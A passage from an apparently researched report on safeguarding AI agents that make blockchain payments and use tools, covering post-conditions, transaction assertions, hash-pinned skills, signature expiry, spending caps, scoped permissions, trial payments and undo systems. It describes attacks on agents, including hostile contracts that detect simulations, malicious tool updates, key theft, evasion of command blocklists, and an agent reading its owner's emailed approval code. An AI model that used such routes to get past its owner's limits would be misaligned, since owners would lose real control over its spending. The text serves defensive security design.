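Stacks, another blockchain, builds post-conditions into its basic rules. According to Stacks' *Post Conditions*, they are part of the signed transaction, and no contract can alter them. In the strict "deny" mode, a transaction fails if it moves any asset that its post-conditions don't mention.

In an example from the Stacks documentation, a user expects to pay 2 STX (the chain's currency) for a digital collectible, but the contract also tries to take some of the user's other tokens. The post-conditions list only the payment and the collectible, so the hidden transfer cancels the purchase.

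These post-conditions cover what accounts send. Hiro, which makes developer tools for Stacks, points out that they can't guarantee what the user receives. The website's developer usually writes them, so a hostile site can propose loose ones. The wallet displays them before it sends the transaction, but the user or agent has to notice if they allow too much.

Ethereum has no equivalent yet. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes assertions that run after the rest of a transaction and can inspect all its net changes to balances, stored data and contract code. If an assertion fails, the network undoes the transaction's main effects but keeps the fee. Without that fee, an attacker could make the network do a great deal of work and then cancel the transaction for free.

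An assertion can receive false information. If it looks up a market price to decide whether a swap was fair, the swap has already run and may have changed that price. A contract that the assertion calls might also detect the assertion and return a different value, which is the red pill problem again. Forshtat and colleagues therefore advise comparing the result with values fixed at signing, such as the 4.901 WETH in the swap.

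The developers of Geth, a widely used program for running an Ethereum node, rank the proposal among the most critical security improvements to Ethereum. However, *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) lists it only as "considered" for an upcoming upgrade. *Hegotá*, the Ethereum website's page on that upgrade, gives an expected but unconfirmed date in the second quarter of 2027.

In the developers' discussion of *EIP-7906*, one participant reports a working demonstration on a test network. Another objects that a failed assertion could hurt companies that pay users' network fees in exchange for tokens, because it would undo the user's repayment but not the fee. Supporters reply that the company can collect the tokens before the part of the transaction that an assertion can undo, but the objector believes this would push such transactions out of the public pool.

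Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, already enforces a different kind of assertion. Linea says that, under a system built by the company Phylax, an application's developers register rules, such as a limit on how far the value in a pool may fall, and the network rejects any transaction that would break them. Linea names the applications Euler, Malda, Denaria and Turtle Club as users, but its announcement contains product claims and no measurements. The system protects honest applications from attackers, but it gives little help to a user whose agent deals with a hostile application, because that application's developers choose its rules.

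### What a bound leaves out

A post-condition stops only the kinds of harm its author thought to include. The security company Hypernative (2025) describes a real theft in which attackers broke into the systems of Kiln, which managed staking (locking up currency to help run a blockchain and earn rewards) for the cryptocurrency company SwissBorg. The attackers altered a routine transaction so that it also gave them authority to withdraw from several of SwissBorg's accounts.

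A bound on who may withdraw could have stopped that transaction, but a bound on balances probably would not have, because changing who controls an account doesn't change its balance. Stacks had to extend its post-conditions for a similar reason. They originally covered only transfers, so a contract could change a user's staking position without violating any of them. A later upgrade added conditions on staking.

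Ghosh's guard covers some of these gaps by limiting leftover allowances and checking who owns the user's contracts. Lighthouse's example likewise requires that nobody else has permission to spend from the account. But harm can also come through another transaction. Forshtat and colleagues note that an assertion does not restrict an allowance the user granted earlier or a transfer to another blockchain that finishes later.

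A minimum output protects a buyer only if the attacker doesn't control the contract of the token being bought. The buyer of a trap token can require at least 1,000 tokens and receive exactly 1,000, then find that nobody can sell them. The token's contract can also report a false balance.

Consensys Diligence (2024), which audited the wallet maker MetaMask's system for delegating authority, advised users to be "extra cautious when relying only on the balance change". Forshtat and colleagues go further and want developers to treat an incomplete assertion as no better than none. That seems too strong, since a bound on balances would still have stopped the "Claim" theft. But their claim is true for anyone who takes more risk because they believe the bound covers everything.

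### Fixed versions

The owner can make sure that the skills and local tools an agent uses are the same ones that passed vetting. The vetting system records a hash of their files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The agent recomputes the hash before each use and refuses to run anything that doesn't match. This prevents a rug pull that depends on replacing those files.

MCP does not require any such check. According to *MCP-38*, trust in a server depends only on its web address or its location on the user's machine. The catalogue recommends signed tool descriptions and packages that the user fetches by hash. A signature gives a different guarantee from a hash. It shows who published a version, but a publisher who turns malicious can still sign a harmful update.

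Tools that update themselves make this harder, because each new version needs vetting again. More than half of the tools in *MCPEvol-Bench* had changed or disappeared between versions. The agent also goes without an update's security fixes until someone approves it. For example, Rashidi describes a second flaw in Claude Code, which let a malicious project steal access keys before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.65, so anyone who had locked their copy to an earlier version would have kept the flaw.

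A hash also doesn't help if the original vetting missed something harmful in the files, as in the tests by Ji and colleagues, because it only locks in the harmful version. And it doesn't cover anything the skill downloads later, such as the product list that one ClawHub skill fetched from its publisher at each use.

A user can record a hash of a remote server's tool descriptions but not of the program behind them. Similarly, a wallet can check the hash of a contract's public code, but that hash doesn't cover the contract's stored data, which the attackers changed in the "Claim" theft.

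### Approvals that expire

A signature can also lapse if nobody uses it soon. OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) explains that the network accepts an ordinary Solana transaction only while the recent block it refers to is among the latest 151. New blocks are due every 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, so a signature lasts

151 × 0.4 ≈ 60 seconds to 151 × 0.6 ≈ 91 seconds

OtterSec uses this to protect groups whose members can't be sure what they are signing. One member signs and submits a transaction, then everyone waits two minutes. By then, any other signature an attacker obtained from that member has expired, so if nothing unexpected has appeared on the chain, the next member can sign. The procedure works only if no member has a durable nonce, the feature that let the Drift attackers keep their approvals for later.

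Fireblocks, which stores cryptocurrency for companies, writes that 60 to 90 seconds is often too short when several accounts have to sign and a transaction must pass internal approval. It uses durable nonces to give signers more time, but may cancel a fully signed transaction that nobody sends within about 10 minutes, which prevents an approval from lasting indefinitely.

An expiry time limits how long an attacker has to act, but not what the attacker can do in that time. The victim of the "Claim" theft signed about 30 seconds after the contract changed, so a 60-second limit on the signature would not have prevented it. A short expiry time is most useful together with a post-condition, which restricts what the transaction can do.

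### Caps and narrow permissions

If all these measures miss an attack, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an ordinary private key is poorly suited to an agent because whoever holds it controls the whole account. A simple alternative is to give the agent a separate account with a small balance. The owner then risks that balance and any other funds the account has permission to spend.

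A smart account, which is a wallet in the form of a contract, allows finer control. It can give an agent a key that works only under certain conditions. Alqithami gives the example of a key that can spend up to 100 USDC a day until a set date. The account checks each request before carrying it out, so the agent can't exceed the limit even if a hostile page or contract has misled it.

MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists the limits that developers can put on delegated authority. These can restrict which contracts and functions the agent may call, how much a balance may change, and how many tokens the agent may transfer in each period. Another limit releases money at a set rate per second. The developer has to choose these limits, and MetaMask warns that a delegation without any carries the full authority of the original account.

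Under a cap of C per period, an attacker who controls the agent during n periods can take at most

n × C

With a cap of $100 a day, an owner who takes a week to notice theft could lose up to $800, because a week that starts partway through one daily period ends in the eighth. The cap also applies to legitimate spending, so an owner who sets it low enough to make theft unimportant may have to approve many ordinary purchases by hand.

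Circle, which issues USDC, offers caps per transaction, day, week or month for agents' wallets, along with lists of permitted and blocked addresses. According to *I-HITL* (2026), changing these limits requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the account's owner. If the agent can also read that email, the code no longer guarantees that a person approved the change.

Errors in the limits themselves are harder to rule out. Consensys Diligence (2025) audited MetaMask's per-period caps and found no critical design flaw, but found a few unusual cases with potentially significant unintended effects. *Caveats reference* and Circle's documentation describe what the products do but do not measure how much theft the limits have prevented.

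Several policies together can also allow more than the owner intended. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, approves a request if any active policy allows it. If an owner has a $50 policy for daily expenses and forgets to remove a $1,000 policy for emergencies, the agent can spend $1,000 on an ordinary purchase. To guard against this, AESP requires a person to authorise any change that gives the agent more freedom.

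The same principle applies to passwords and access keys. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent a temporary permission for each part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. An agent that needed a customer database for one report can't be tricked into opening it during the next job. But a person or program has to divide the task correctly and decide what each part needs.

Rashidi reports that the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a fixed policy before allowing it, reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. Its developers assume that attackers can't tamper with the system that enforces the policy. Rashidi adds that all the enforcement systems in the survey depend on the policy's author being honest and don't address mistakes in the policy itself.

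Such mistakes seem to be common. ShellSieve, another system in Rashidi's survey, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be evaded, depending on the type of evasion. A list of permitted actions is usually safer because it blocks any action its author forgot, though this includes harmless actions.

### Small trials, delays and undo

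An agent can limit its risk by sending a small payment first, such as $10 to a contract before sending $10,000. The $10 payment is a live transaction, so it contains no simulated values that the contract could use to detect a test. But the contract can check the amount, and it could process small payments correctly while keeping large ones. In that case, a successful $10 payment would not be evidence that the $10,000 payment is safe.

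A contract could also process an account's first few payments normally, whatever their size. Similarly, in the theft from the Jaredfromsubway trading bot, early trades did no harm, but later ones left the attacker with a usable permission. No one appears to have published measurements of how often hostile contracts do no harm during small trials, so it is hard to know how much a successful trial should reassure an agent.

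Splitting the whole payment into equal parts gives a firmer guarantee. If an agent makes ten swaps of $1,000 and checks the result of each before starting the next, a contract that keeps one payment gets at most $1,000. The agent pays ten network fees, and the price may move between swaps. The limit holds only if each swap is complete before the next begins. If the agent is making deposits instead, a contract that starts stealing funds at the tenth deposit can take all $10,000.

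Checks on each result also have to cover permissions. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) compares several checks on agents' payments, including one that rejects any payment that would leave an allowance behind. The bot's later trades would have failed such a check.

For large or unusual actions, the owner can add a delay or require approval. A delay helps if someone is watching and can cancel the action, but it makes the agent useless for anything urgent. A person asked for approval may see the same false preview as the agent, or the harmless version of a cloaked page. Approval is most useful when the person checks something the attacker can't influence, such as whether the owner wanted to make the payment.

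Frequent requests for approval are also a burden. Rashidi describes YoloFS, whose developers reviewed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They found that agents' owners often had to choose between allowing access to everything and constantly approving actions. YoloFS stages the agent's changes so the owner can review them before they take effect and restore an earlier copy if something goes wrong. This review can be more reliable than a preview because the owner sees the changes the agent actually made.

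Other systems make it easier to undo an agent's work. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last copy, and can save or restore an agent's environment in less than 10 milliseconds, according to Rashidi. Another system in the survey groups an agent's actions into units that either succeed completely or leave no trace. In its developers' own tests, it intercepted every high-risk command, and every attempt to undo a unit succeeded.

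Those results apply to changes within the system's control. Restoring a folder can bring back a deleted file, but it can't reverse a payment on a blockchain or recall an email. On the web, an agent generally has to send a request to a site's server before it can change anything there. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, which applies its rules to these requests rather than to individual clicks, so it can stop an action before it leaves the user's machine.

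Leaking a secret is the clearest example of an action that can't be undone. The owner can replace a stolen password, but whoever used it may already have copied the customer records it protected. Nothing can make those records private again, so the agent needs to work without access to them or behind a control that blocks them from leaving.
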